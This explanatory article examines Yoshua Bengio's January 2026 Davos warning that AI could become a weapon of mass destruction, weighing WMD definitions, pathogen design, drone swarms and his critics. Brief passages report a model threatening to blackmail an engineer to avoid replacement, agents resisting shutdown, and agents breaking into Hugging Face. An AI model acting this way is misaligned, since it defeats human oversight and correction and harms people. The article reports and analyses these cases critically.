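# Yoshua Bengio's January 2026 warning that AI could become a weapon of mass destruction

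## What Bengio said at Davos

On 19 January 2026 the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio warned that artificial intelligence (AI) could become a weapon of mass destruction. He was speaking in an interview with the Indian channel Business Today TV in Davos, the Swiss resort where the World Economic Forum holds its annual meeting of politicians, executives and academics. Bengio is one of the researchers whose work made present-day AI possible, and he chairs an international scientific report on its risks.

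According to Sharma (2026), in *Godfather of AI Yoshua Bengio warns that AI 'could become' a weapon*, Bengio was asked whether AI is a weapon of mass destruction today. "Not now, but it could become," he replied, because "Intelligence gives power, and power can be weaponised." He said the technology that helps scientists design new drugs "could also be used to design new pathogens", meaning viruses or microbes that cause disease. Specialists call such technology dual-use because it can serve both peaceful and harmful ends. He also complained that developers keep making their systems more powerful while "we don't have the equivalent of a steering wheel or a brake".

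The phrase "weapon of mass destruction" may not be Bengio's. It appears in Sharma's paraphrase of the question and in the headline, where only "could become" is in quotation marks. Bengio accepted the phrase, with a condition, but doesn't use it in any of the quotations Sharma prints. The call for international regulation and "red lines" (uses or capabilities of AI to forbid outright) is also Sharma's summary, as is the advice to plan for human-level AI within a decade.

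Business Today put the recording online the same evening with a short description but no transcript (Zarabi, 2026, *AI Godfather Yoshua Bengio Warns Of Risks As World Races Ahead*), so the exact wording depends on Sharma's article. The substance is better supported. The summary of a clip, Business Today's *Godfather Of AI On Promise, Power And The Danger Of Losing Control* (2026), repeats the line about intelligence, power and weapons, though it comes from the same newsroom. Stronger support comes from a panel the next day, which the digital-policy site dig.watch transcribed in *Next Phase of Intelligence* (2026). Bengio said there that the AI systems now free for anyone to download do more good than harm, and made the same claim as "not now, but it could become" when he said that the world must take care "when we reach a level of capability where AI can be weaponized".

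### Who Bengio is

Bengio was born in Paris in 1964 and has taught at the Université de Montréal since 1993. He founded Mila, Quebec's AI institute. He works on deep learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns from examples through a neural network, a large web of simple calculations. One of his best-known papers, from around 2000, gave networks a way to represent the meaning of words as numbers, so that a program can recognise the same idea in different phrasing (Pomeroy and Whiting, 2026, *'Godfather of AI' Yoshua Bengio on why AI can behave unpredictably*). He shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun.

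For most of that career he did not campaign about AI's dangers. He dates the change to January 2023, about two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. In an interview for Radio Davos, the World Economic Forum's podcast, he said that he was excited at first when he played with the program. Then he began to think about how hard it is to be sure that a neural network will behave well, and about theoretical reasons to expect that it will not. He had read those arguments before, but he was moved by the thought of his one-year-old grandchild, and whether the child would be alive and living in a democracy in twenty years. In March 2023 he signed an open letter that asked AI laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months.

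Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned at a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, write that 29 countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD (a group of mostly rich economies) each nominated an adviser. More than 100 experts contributed, and the independent writers kept control of the content. The 2026 edition came out in early February, shortly after Davos.

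He also founded LawZero, a non-profit organisation that started work in June 2025 and is developing what he calls Scientist AI, a system meant to make honest predictions and have no goals of its own. The governments of Canada and Germany awarded LawZero CAN$300 million in September 2026, according to The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026). Because Bengio raises money for a remedy to the danger he warns about, there is reason to check his premises against other people's evidence, though not to dismiss the warning, which he was giving two years before LawZero existed.

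### Models, agents and alignment

His argument depends on how developers make AI systems. Older AI followed rules that engineers wrote. A frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, is a neural network whose behaviour depends on a vast number of adjustable values called parameters. Developers set these values through training instead of writing them by hand.

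Training starts with pre-training, in which engineers run the network over an enormous quantity of text and have it repeatedly predict the next word (strictly, the next fragment of a word). The network assigns a probability to every candidate, and the error is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to the word that came next. A probability of 1 gives an error of 0, one half gives about 0.7, and one in a hundred gives about 4.6. An algorithm then calculates how a small change in each parameter would alter the error, and shifts all the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers it. After a very large number of these steps, the network can write fluently and answer questions on most subjects that people have written about, including biology and computer code. Developers then train it further, adjusting the parameters to make it more likely to produce answers that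 human raters prefer or solutions that pass an automatic check.

Bengio draws two conclusions from this. The first is that developers choose the material and the scoring but not the resulting behaviour, and he compared the process to raising a tiger cub without knowing what sort of adult it will be. He also suspects that models pick up human drives, including the wish to survive, along with human language, because pre-training rewards them for imitating people. He gave this to Radio Davos as a possible explanation ("one reason might be").

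His other explanation for the survival behaviour concerns AI agents, systems that take a series of actions towards a goal without a person approving each one. An agent can find and book a flight, for example, while a chatbot only answers questions about it. In Center for Humane Technology's *The Race to Build God* (2026), a conversation recorded the same week in Davos, Bengio divided intelligence into understanding the world and acting on that understanding to reach goals, and said that developers had lately focused more and more on action. An agent has to break its assignment into intermediate steps, and nobody can check them all. Some may be steps that its operators would have forbidden. Nearly every assignment is easier to finish if the agent keeps running, so an agent can resist shutdown even when its goal is harmless. He cited an experiment in which a model threatened to blackmail an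 engineer who was about to replace it. An AI would not need to be conscious to behave this way, and Bengio told Radio Davos he would rather avoid the word "consciousness".

Alignment is the task of making an AI system behave as people intend. Bengio said this is difficult partly because nobody can state a goal with complete precision, and a capable system may exploit the difference between what people say and what they mean. He compared this to companies finding loopholes in the laws a parliament writes, a process that never ends. Instructions can also conflict. If someone asks an AI to make a lot of money and obey the law, at some point it will be unable to do both, and nobody knows which instruction it will follow. When the Radio Davos host asked why developers do not give their models a set of basic rules, Bengio answered that they do, but that it does not work because models follow instructions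 about as imperfectly as people do.

Bengio pointed out at Davos that successful alignment would still leave open who picks the goals. The pathogen example, in which a model faithfully carries out a terrorist's request, is a case of misuse, where people deliberately use an AI system to cause harm. In a loss of control, a system acts against its operators' instructions and they cannot reliably stop or correct it. A month before Davos, Bengio (2025) had separated these dangers in *Advanced AI as a Global Public Good and a Global Risk* and added a third, the concentration of power in the hands of those who own the strongest systems. He did not keep them separate in the Business Today interview, where his answer about weapons was mainly about misuse and his remark about the missing steering wheel and brake was about control.

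### The rest of his week, and the word "binding"

Bengio spoke at several other events around the annual meeting, and the quality of the record varies.

- On 20 January he sat on the panel "Next Phase of Intelligence", part of the Forum's programme, with the computer scientists Yejin Choi and Eric Xing and the historian Yuval Noah Harari. Nicholas Thompson, chief executive of The Atlantic, moderated. A transcript exists.
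- The same day he was due at a roundtable on trust in AI at AI House Davos. LatticeFlow AI's *AI House Davos 2026* (2026) lists him among the speakers, which shows what the organisers planned but not what he said.
- On 21 January he took part in a roundtable hosted by TIME magazine. dig.watch's *Davos roundtable calls for responsible AI growth* paraphrases his remarks.
- He recorded the Radio Davos interview during the meeting. The Forum published an edited version in April 2026 and offers a full transcript, which speech-recognition software produced and which contains some obvious errors.
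- At Human Change House, a venue on the town's main promenade, he talked with Tristan Harris of the Center for Humane Technology, an American group that criticises the technology industry's incentives. Kenneth Cukier of The Economist moderated. The Center released the recording on 19 February.

The longer transcripts include Bengio's proposals in his own words, which the Business Today article does not. On Radio Davos he called international coordination the only way to manage the more catastrophic risks, because a model developed in one country might help someone in another start a pandemic or a cyberattack in a third. He wanted national regulation "or other kind of incentives" for the companies, along with coordination between governments. He said governments should discuss treaties and how each party could verify that the others comply, but he saw "very little" political will for any of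 it. On the panel he cited nuclear treaties and the European Union as evidence that states can manage this kind of coordination, and said that no single company or government should control the most dangerous systems.

Speaking with Harris, Bengio said that many company leaders understand the danger but believe their companies will disappear if they stop competing, so the pressure has to come from outside. He suggested mechanisms along the lines of compulsory liability insurance, which would give insurers a financial stake in developers' safety. When Cukier pressed him on what would bring change, he said public opinion mattered most, because companies dislike looking bad and governments respond to voters.

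The word "binding", which accounts of Bengio's position often use for the rules he wants, does not appear in the Radio Davos transcript or in the published conversation with Harris, and Sharma does not quote him using it. Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025), publicity for a campaign Bengio endorsed, warns of what may happen without "binding international rules". Bengio's own statement for the campaign asks for international collaboration and red lines but does not use the word.

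"Binding" is still a fair summary of his view, because a treaty binds the states that ratify it and there would be little point in verifying promises that nobody had to keep. He was more explicit by 23 September 2026, when he asked in *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council* for licences for frontier AI, compulsory liability insurance, and proof to independent experts that a system is safe before anyone trains it. Those measures need the force of law. At Davos he had left more room for softer incentives and had not set out a detailed legal scheme.

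### Optimism four days earlier

On 15 January, four days before the Business Today interview, Fortune published a seemingly opposite message. Bengio told Goldman (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yoshua Bengio says he's found a fix*, that his optimism had risen "by a big margin" over the past year. Three years earlier he had felt "desperate" and had no idea how anyone could solve the problem. Now he was "very confident" that developers could build AI systems without hidden goals. He credited a line of research at LawZero rather than a single breakthrough, and he conceded that few specialists in catastrophic risk share his confidence.

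The two statements are compatible. Bengio is optimistic that a technical solution exists, but he said on Radio Davos that whether it will arrive in time is a separate question. He also said he did not know when really dangerous capabilities would appear, and that it might take years, a decade or two decades. When Cukier remarked that Bengio had solved the problem, Bengio replied that he had a theory, and that building the system might take years and a great deal of capital.

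Bengio was more worried about politics than engineering. A dependable technical safeguard might stop a stranger from getting help with a weapon, at least where the developer keeps the model on its own computers, but it would not stop an owner or a government from using a well-behaved AI for military advantage or to entrench a dictatorship. He had told Goldman that even a safe method could do harm "in the wrong hands", and gave this as a reason for LawZero's new board, whose members include Harari and the president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace.

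On Radio Davos, Bengio described himself as agnostic about the outcome and did not predict that AI would become a weapon of mass destruction. He mentioned a poll, without naming it, in which 40% of machine-learning researchers saw a 10% chance of catastrophe. He argued that a 10% risk to democracy or human survival is unacceptable whatever the benefits, and that society should work to reduce it to one in a million. Because he argues from uncertainty, his case can hold despite a good deal of doubt about any particular route to disaster, but only if the risk is more than negligible.

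His tone had hardened by September. After OpenAI disclosed that a group of its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, he told the news agency AFP that humanity was "losing control" of the technology, The Korea Times reported. A week later he told the Security Council that the dangers were "real and imminent", but also that he was confident people can create AI that stays under their control.

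## What counts as a weapon of mass destruction, and whether AI could be one

Bengio did not define "weapon of mass destruction". Governments and lawyers have defined it in several ways, and AI could fit only some of those definitions.

The United Nations (UN) Commission for Conventional Armaments set the standard international definition in 1948, when it had to decide which weapons were outside its remit. Its first resolution, restated in the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' *New weapons of mass destruction* (1979), listed nuclear explosives, weapons that spread radioactive material, and chemical or biological weapons that can kill. It also covered "any weapons developed in the future" that match the atomic bomb or the other listed weapons in destructive effect.

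AI could qualify only under that last clause, so it would have to be a weapon with effects comparable to those of the listed ones. The commission set no minimum number of deaths, and it left the comparison loose because the listed weapons differ so much. The Hiroshima bomb killed tens of thousands of people within a day, while the 1995 sarin attack on the Tokyo underground killed 14.

During the commission's debates, an American adviser, Franklin A. Lindsay, proposed a test based only on effects. According to TIME's *Apocalypse, Up-to-Date*, he wanted to count any "instrument or invention" that could destroy life and property on the scale of a plague, flood, famine or earthquake. AI is plainly an invention, so under Lindsay's wording the only question would be whether it could do that much harm. The commission kept the word "weapon", and much of the argument about AI depends on whether it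 counts as one.

American criminal law defines the term far more broadly. Section 2332a of Title 18 of the U.S. Code makes it a crime to use a weapon of mass destruction, or to threaten, attempt or conspire to use one. It covers chemical, biological and radiological weapons, as well as any "destructive device", which includes ordinary bombs, grenades and mines. It sets no minimum number of victims. Prosecutors used the section against the surviving Boston Marathon bomber after two homemade bombs killed three people in 2013. Congress has changed the definition more than once, and between 1998 and 2004 it excluded chemical weapons as defined elsewhere in the code. The section has no clause for future inventions. If someone used an AI model to help plan a biological attack, a prosecutor could charge them under the section, but the weapon in the indictment would be the pathogen.

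Officials and AI companies often use the category "chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear" (CBRN), which is roughly the UN list without the clause on future weapons. The four types are convenient for testing, because an examiner can check whether a model helps with any of them, but AI itself cannot be on the list.

Carus (2012), in *Defining "Weapons of Mass Destruction" (Revised)*, traced the term through disarmament negotiations, Soviet and Russian military doctrine, and American security policy and politics. Zachary Kallenborn, an analyst of drones and unconventional weapons, wrote in an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point that Carus found twenty definitions in use within the US government alone. In a forecast for the National Defense University, Carus and a colleague expected the meaning to remain "uncertain and controversial in 2030". The UN wording is the most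 useful of the three for judging Bengio's claim, because it is the only one that allows for weapons not yet invented.

### Four things the warning might mean

The sentence "AI could become a weapon of mass destruction" has at least four readings, and they call for different remedies.

- AI is itself the weapon. Someone aims the system at a target and the system does the damage.
- AI is a component of a weapon, for example the part that picks targets or advises on a nuclear launch.
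- AI helps people make a weapon, as a skilled adviser might, and the finished weapon contains no AI.
- AI causes comparable harm with nobody wielding it, because a system pursues a goal that its operators never intended.

Asked whether AI is a weapon of mass destruction, Bengio said that it could become one, wording that suggests AI itself would be the weapon. But the only example Sharma reports him giving was the design of pathogens, in which AI helps people make the weapon, which is the pathogen. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) likewise describes malicious actors using AI to develop weapons of mass destruction.

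Bengio's example is a case of dual use. A program that predicts whether a compound is toxic helps chemists discard dangerous drug candidates, but it could also help someone looking for a poison. A developer cannot simply remove the harmful use, because both uses depend on the same knowledge. Nuclear physics is also dual-use, but *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) points out that fission requires rare materials and complex infrastructure, whereas an AI model spreads cheaply once its developer releases it.

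Bengio's words also support the reading in which nobody wields the AI, though they come from another part of the interview, where he was not talking about weapons. Sharma quotes him on agents whose goals do not quite match human values, "or if the system finds a shortcut that is harmful to humans". In *AI and Catastrophic Risk*, Bengio (2023) had already described "rogue AIs" that would carry out harmful goals whether or not any human intended the outcome.

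Sharma quotes nothing about AI as a component of a weapon, although other people worry about that. HDIAC's *The Future of Destruction*, an undated article from a US defence information centre, has a section headed "Artificial Intelligence as a Weapon of Mass Destruction", but its case rests largely on AI's use inside autonomous weapon systems. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a race to build stronger AI would speed up the automation of warfare and shorten the time for decisions in a crisis, and that governments might then delegate nuclear launch decisions to AI. Several states have given assurances that seem to rule this out, but the paper gives two reasons to doubt that every nuclear power would keep to them. The Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent for automating such decisions, and a weaker state that is losing ground might want something similar.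 The paper also accepts that AI might decide more rationally than people do. In this scenario, AI changes how likely existing nuclear weapons are to be fired, rather than being a weapon of mass destruction itself.

The evidence therefore best supports reading Bengio's answer as a claim that AI could help people make such weapons. If so, the headline is imprecise, because the UN definition would cover the pathogen but not the AI model. This doesn't make the danger smaller, but it changes the remedy, since a government would want to control who can get which kinds of help, as well as who owns what.

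### Five test cases

The UN's 1948 definition mentions only the weapon and its destructive effect. The user and the intent are also worth considering, because they often determine whether something is a weapon at all. For example, hijackers turned four airliners into weapons on 11 September 2001, though airliners are not designed as weapons.

| Example | Is there a weapon? | Who uses it? | Is there intent to harm? | Could it cause mass casualties? |
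|---|---|---|---|---|
| A file of model weights | No | Nobody, until someone runs it | No | Not by itself |
| A model that designs pathogens | The pathogen, once someone makes it | Whoever asks for the design | Depends on the user | Yes, if someone makes and releases the pathogen |
| Software that disables a power grid | Yes | The attacker | Yes | Perhaps, indirectly |
| An armed drone swarm | Yes | The force that launches it | Yes, though software picks the targets | Yes, with enough drones |
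| An agent that has escaped its operators | Not unless it obtains one | Nobody | No human intent | In principle |

**Model weights** are a model's trained parameters, stored as a long list of numbers. They do nothing until someone runs them on a computer. Their closest nuclear counterparts, though imperfect, are enriched uranium and bomb designs, which states guard closely although neither is a weapon. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. One of them compares AI chips with uranium and notes that the release of trained weights has no direct nuclear parallel. People can easily copy the file, and its developer cannot recall the copies. A government could have good reason to protect weights strictly without classing them as a weapon.

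A model that designs pathogens is closer to laboratory equipment. Researchers use experiments called uplift studies to test how much such a model adds to what a would-be attacker could find with a search engine. The model's purpose also matters. If a government trained it for a biological weapons programme, it would be part of that programme, but a laboratory could use a model with identical parameters to develop vaccines, and an inspector could not tell which was which from the file alone.

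**Software that disables a power grid** is a better candidate for AI as the weapon itself, at least if the AI finds its own way through the network during the attack. If a model only wrote malicious code beforehand, it helped to make the weapon. It is doubtful whether such an attack would kill enough people to qualify. People would die because hospital equipment, heating or water pumps stopped, so the number would depend on the season, the backup supplies and the length of the blackout. A few hours without power would not compare with a nuclear or biological attack, but several weeks in winter might. The attack would meet Lindsay's proposed test sooner, because that test counted destroyed property as well as lives.

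**The armed drone swarm** fits the definition best. Kallenborn argued in his article for the Modern War Institute that governments should class armed, fully autonomous swarms as weapons of mass destruction, meaning groups of cooperating drones that move by themselves and select their own targets. He reasoned that an attacker could add drones until the swarm exceeded any death toll chosen as the threshold. The chipmaker Intel flew 100 drones at once in 2016 and 2,018 in 2018, and bombs on all 2,018 could certainly cause mass casualties. He added that people may be unable to control a very large swarm, so software would have to choose the targets. That software would need to tell a rake from a rifle and recognise a wounded soldier who is no longer fighting.

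The argument about numbers would also make incendiary bombs weapons of mass destruction. American bombers used them to kill something like 100,000 people in Tokyo in a single night in March 1945, but the UN list leaves them out (though the American statute covers them). Kallenborn answers that conventional weapons face limits on size and impact that swarms mostly do not. Yet *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor*, a chapter on military AI and global catastrophe, found that production limits and costs still made swarms uncompetitive with existing means of mass destruction. Defenders can also adapt, and Kallenborn conceded that states might hang nets everywhere. His closest real case was an attack by ten crude drones on a Russian base in Syria in January 2018, and the two sides gave conflicting accounts of the damage.

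His other argument, that swarms cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians, is weaker now. He thought reliable discrimination might need near-human AI, which he considered unlikely in the near future, if ever. AI has advanced much since then, though a commander who did not care about civilians would have no reason to use the better software. *Swarms of Mass Destruction*, START's summary of a later talk by Kallenborn, compares swarms to chemical weapons, non-contagious biological weapons and perhaps small nuclear ones. Matching a chemical weapon would be enough under the UN definition, which does not require a future weapon to match an atomic bomb. A very large swarm could therefore plausibly qualify, but a dozen armed drones would not.

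**An escaped agent** fits the definition worst, because nobody built it as a weapon or is using it as one. The nearest comparisons are a reactor accident or a natural pandemic. Either can do enormous harm, but nobody calls the Chernobyl reactor a weapon of mass destruction. If the agent got hold of a real biological weapon, that weapon would meet the definition and the agent would be its user. The commission had no reason to consider that possibility in 1948. AI agents did break into outside computer systems in 2026, but those incidents fell far short of mass casualties. Loss of control is one of Bengio's main concerns, but "weapon of mass destruction", his interviewer's phrase, describes it poorly.

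### The dispute over the label

People who defend the comparison with weapons of mass destruction mostly value it because it conveys scale. Bengio made a similar comparison in 2023, when he, Hinton and the heads of several AI companies signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Their fellow laureate LeCun publicly disagreed. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) uses nuclear arms control as its model for governing military AI, partly because AI researchers already share intuitions about nuclear deterrence. It acknowledges that no historical analogy captures AI completely.

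Bloomberg's *Tech Chiefs at Davos Highlight AI’s Power as a Geopolitical Tool* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, compared AI chips to nuclear weapons in the week of Bengio's interview. His comparison applied to chips, which are physical goods that customs officers can stop, rather than to AI models.

The label would also connect AI to existing rules. The Outer Space Treaty and the Seabed Treaty restrict where states may place weapons of mass destruction, and neither defines the term precisely. Kallenborn argued that both would apply to drone swarms if swarms counted as such weapons. Governments could also extend the export controls and specialised agencies they already have for these weapons. These measures would be useful for swarms, which are physical objects, but limits on where weapons may be placed seem less useful for a chatbot that answers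 questions on virology.

Critics reply that nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, while AI is a general-purpose technology with uses across the economy. Hatz found this objection repeatedly in the literature. Most of those uses are harmless or beneficial, and calling all of AI a weapon of mass destruction would be like calling chemistry one because of nerve gas. Defenders can answer that nuclear technology also has peaceful uses. *Superintelligence Strategy* notes that it gave societies a new source of energy. States have also banned chemical weapons while keeping their chemical industries. This answer works, but it concedes much of the objection, because states banned the weapons, not the science. By the same logic, the label could apply to a particular AI-based weapon, such as a swarm, but not to AI as a whole.

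Another worry is that the label would lead soldiers and intelligence agencies to take over AI and run it in secret. The nuclear record that Hatz reviews is mixed on secrecy. Before the atomic bomb existed, the physicist Leó Szilárd urged his colleagues to keep their work on fission quiet, with limited or ambiguous success. Soviet spies later got past the security of the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the bomb. According to one study in the review, secrecy can badly damage deliberation inside organisations and the trust that cooperation needs. That damage could be serious for AI, because outside researchers find many of the flaws in models. Some secrecy about pathogens is still sensible, whether or not AI gets the label.

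Fear of the bomb also led governments to seriously discuss plans between 1944 and 1951 that would normally have looked naive. One was the Baruch Plan, an American proposal to put dangerous nuclear activities under an international body. It failed, partly because the Soviet Union saw it as a way to lock in the American lead. People who want ambitious rules for AI could take encouragement from governments' willingness to consider such plans, but a government that is behind in AI may well suspect that the rules would lock in its rivals' lead.

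The term also has a poor political history. Kallenborn, in *In Defense of 'WMD'*, acknowledged that many people cannot separate it from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which the US government justified by claiming that Iraq had weapons, which inspectors never found. On 15 December 2025, five weeks before Bengio's interview, President Donald Trump signed an order that classed illicit fentanyl, a synthetic opioid, as a weapon of mass destruction. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Designating Fentanyl as a Weapon of Mass Destruction* (2025), describes the drug as "closer to a chemical weapon than a narcotic". Jacobson (2025), writing for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, noted that no president had classed a narcotic this way before and that Trump had exaggerated the number of deaths.

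Fentanyl has killed many Americans, but dealers generally don't intend to kill their customers. The order therefore applied the word "weapon" to mass deaths that nobody had set out to cause, as would applying the label to an escaped AI agent. Human Rights Watch's *Trump Labels Fentanyl ‘Weapon of Mass Destruction’* (2025) warned that the designation could lead to militarised law enforcement and abusive military action. Brookings' *Will designating fentanyl as a WMD misfire?* adds that prosecutors might seek the death penalty for dealers, many of whom are users themselves, and that governments that extended the term to one drug after another could weaken controls on actual nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. But it also sees one productive use for the designation, since the United States could bring fentanyl's ingredients into an existing programme that screens cargo for nuclear smuggling.

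Hatz offers the broadest defence of the nuclear comparison. Many of the works in the review do not depend on AI and nuclear weapons being closely alike, because they use nuclear history to borrow concepts, learn what failed and widen the range of policies people will consider. This defence is persuasive for an analogy but much less so for a legal classification, which, unlike an analogy, can change which agency has jurisdiction, how long someone goes to prison and whether the armed forces get involved.

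Bengio's case for red lines relies only on an analogy between AI and nuclear weapons. In Sharma's summary, he wanted red lines "similar to those used for nuclear weapons". Diplomats would have to name particular acts to write them, such as using AI to design a pathogen for an attack or letting it decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. They could agree to forbid both acts without settling whether AI is a weapon of mass destruction.

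## The argument that intelligence can be turned into a weapon

A ban on particular acts makes sense only if AI could really give people the means to commit them. Bengio's reason for thinking so was the sentence he gave Business Today, that intelligence gives power and power can be weaponised. That sentence skips several steps, most of which he supplied on the panel the next day. In order, the premises are:

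1. Intelligence gives power.
2. Power can be weaponised.
3. AI systems will keep getting more capable.
4. Someone willing to do great harm will have access to the capable systems.
5. Safeguards will not reliably stop that person.

Bengio never set out his reasoning as a list of premises. The premise about safeguards comes from his remark to the panel that the monitors and guardrails companies add against misuse still do not work well enough.

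### What follows from the premises

Anyone who accepts all five premises should conclude that a person who wants to do great harm will at some point be able to use AI for it, with a fair chance of success. This does not establish that AI could cause mass destruction, because the premises do not specify how much power AI will give, and even a kitchen knife can be used as a weapon. The warning needs a stronger first premise, that future AI will give a small group enough power to kill on the scale of a nuclear or biological weapon.

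Bengio said that AI "could become" a weapon of mass destruction. That claim requires only that the argument's premises could all be true together, which is hard to deny. His call for international rules also depends on how probable the premises are, because governments will not accept burdensome restrictions to prevent something barely possible.

A reader can find each of the five premises plausible and still have good reason to doubt the conclusion, because the argument needs all five to hold. The chance of that is the product of each premise's probability, given that the earlier ones hold. If each probability is 90%, the product is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. If four premises are certain and the chance that a malicious person gets access is 50%, the product is 50%. If the four are at 90% and the chance of access is only 10%, the product falls below 7%.

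If AI capability grows very fast, safeguards are more likely to fall behind, so estimating the two probabilities separately and multiplying them gives too low a figure. The product also covers only one route to disaster. Even if no terrorist ever gets access, a government might use AI to build a weapon, or an AI agent might cause a disaster without any malicious person involved.

### Capability and power

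In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor dispute the link between intelligence and power. They argue that "intelligence" is too vague a word for judging how AI will affect the world, and focus instead on power, which they define as "the ability to modify one's environment". In their view, raw intelligence explains rather little of human power, because people today have much the same brains as their distant ancestors but can change the planet's climate using the vast stock of knowledge and tools they have inherited.

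Narayanan and Kapoor accept one of Bengio's premises, that AI capabilities will probably go on increasing indefinitely, but they dispute what happens next. In their account, AI gets out of control in two steps. Capable systems first acquire a lot of power, and people then lose control of them. Researchers who fear superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, tend to assume that nobody can prevent the first step, and they work on alignment to prevent the second. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather stop capable systems from acquiring the power.

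They borrow the methods from ordinary engineering. A company can give an AI agent access only to what its task requires, keep its actions reversible and install circuit breakers that halt it when something looks wrong. They also expect organisations to test a system on minor work before giving it important work. If a robot sent to get paperclips stole them because that was quickest, its owner would shut it down long before anyone put it in charge of a factory. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, a follow-up from September 2025, adds that many limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, so it could not remove them by improving its own design.

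Harari gave an example on the Davos panel that supports both sides of the argument. According to the dig.watch transcript, he asked the audience to imagine dropping an AI in the middle of the African savanna and telling it to take over the world. He said it could do nothing there but would have a much easier time in the financial system, because finance is purely information and an AI needs no hands or legs to trade. He suggested giving a million AIs some seed money and copying the few that turned it into a million dollars. He added that the very simple algorithms behind social media feeds had already done great damage within ten years.

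The savanna example supports Narayanan and Kapoor, since the AI has no power without surroundings it can use. But the financial system already exists, and people built it to respond to anyone who sends the right instructions. Narayanan and Kapoor count financial controls among the protections against a misbehaving AI, while Harari sees finance as the ideal place for an AI to gain influence. Both could be right about different parts of the financial system, because a bank may check large transfers carefully and still hand its trading to software that makes more money than its staff do.

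They expect market forces to favour control, because a poorly controlled system makes too many mistakes to be good business. They allow for an exception if a company is so large that its failure would take everyone else down with it, which could happen if its agent controlled nearly every consumer device.

They also predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple software, at forecasting political events or persuading people to act against their own interests. Either ability would be a direct way to turn intelligence into power over others. Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, a scenario describing a rapid path to superintelligence, objected that there was no reason for evolution to have brought human forecasters close to the best possible performance. They replied that biology was irrelevant because people forecast with tools, including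 AI, and get better as the tools improve. If AI clearly outperforms well-equipped teams in either field, this part of their case will be wrong.

All of this concerns AI systems that gain power for themselves. In Bengio's pathogen example, a person already has money, an address and the ability to do physical work, and the AI contributes knowledge. A terrorist does not have to wait for hospitals and law firms to reorganise around AI, which may take decades. Kapoor and Narayanan conceded this in May 2026 in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* They were replying to the journalist Derek Thompson, who accepted their economic argument but not their view of the dangers. They wrote that their position on misuse depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI, rather than on slow adoption.

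Their distinction therefore weakens Bengio's argument about loss of control more than his argument about weapons, which requires only that intelligence supply something a would-be attacker lacks, not that it bring power in general.

### Safeguards inside and outside the model

Narayanan and Kapoor are more pessimistic than many AI developers about training models to refuse harmful requests. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they write that such training has proved "extremely brittle", and they doubt that anyone can fix it, because whether a request is harmful depends on facts the model does not have. An attacker who wants to trick a company's employee might ask a model to summarise some public profiles and then write a persuasive email, but a marketing department would ask for the same things. A model strict enough to refuse these requests would be useless for marketing.

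They conclude that the main defences should be placed where the attack arrives. The defences against fraudulent email are spam filters, safer browsers and staff training. Biological weapons call for controls on materials and equipment, which work whether the attacker learned from an AI or a textbook. Defenders can use AI too. Google has added language models to its fuzzing tools, programs that feed software many unusual inputs to expose its flaws. Anyone can download fuzzers, which have long found flaws on a scale no person could match, but the Knight First Amendment Institute essay of 2026 reports that they became mainly tools of defence.

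The same essay admits that the internet's early years went badly for defenders, when 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites, and that schools, hospitals and power grids are poorly defended now. The comparison is also less reassuring for biology than for computing. A software company can send a fix to millions of machines overnight, but a vaccine takes far longer to make and deliver.

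Bengio and his critics largely agree that safeguards inside a model will not reliably stop a determined attacker, but they disagree about whether the rest of society can. Narayanan and Kapoor exclude military AI from their analysis because, they say, it involves classified capabilities and needs separate study. A government that used AI to develop weapons would own the laboratories and issue its own permits, so the controls Narayanan and Kapoor recommend would do little to stop it.

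### A sequence that nobody should publish

On the panel, Bengio explained his concern about access with a thought experiment. Biologists are working on ways to write DNA sequences for viruses that do not exist in nature. If a biologist knew the sequence for a virus that could kill half the planet, Bengio thought it obvious that she should not publish it. He concluded that nobody should give everyone a machine that can generate such sequences either, because "there are a lot of crazy people" and others who would use it to destroy their enemies.

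Some invented numbers show why he cares so much about how many people have access. Suppose one person in ten million would use the machine to kill as many people as possible. A hundred million users would include ten such people on average, and the chance of including none would be about one in 22,000. A thousand users, even unvetted, would have about a one in ten thousand chance of including one. If a single successful attack is enough to cause a catastrophe, the good intentions of nearly all users don't prevent it.

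The argument is weakest where it moves from the sequence to the machine. Hardly anyone except vaccine researchers could make good use of the sequence, so keeping it secret would deprive few people of anything useful. The machine might also design vaccines and medicines, and withholding it would deprive everyone of them. Whether to withhold the machine is therefore less obvious, and depends on how likely it is to enable such an attack and how much of its value people could get under supervision. If the virus really could kill four billion people, even a small chance of an attack would outweigh a great deal of convenience.

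The United States had a milder version of this debate after the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, when Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to distribute any bomb-making information on the internet. Kapoor and Narayanan recall that the law that passed covered only people who knowingly aided a crime with their instructions. They take this as a warning against restricting information too broadly. But a home-made bomb kills hundreds of people at worst, and a society that allows published bomb-making instructions could reasonably forbid instructions for making Bengio's virus.

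### The case for openness

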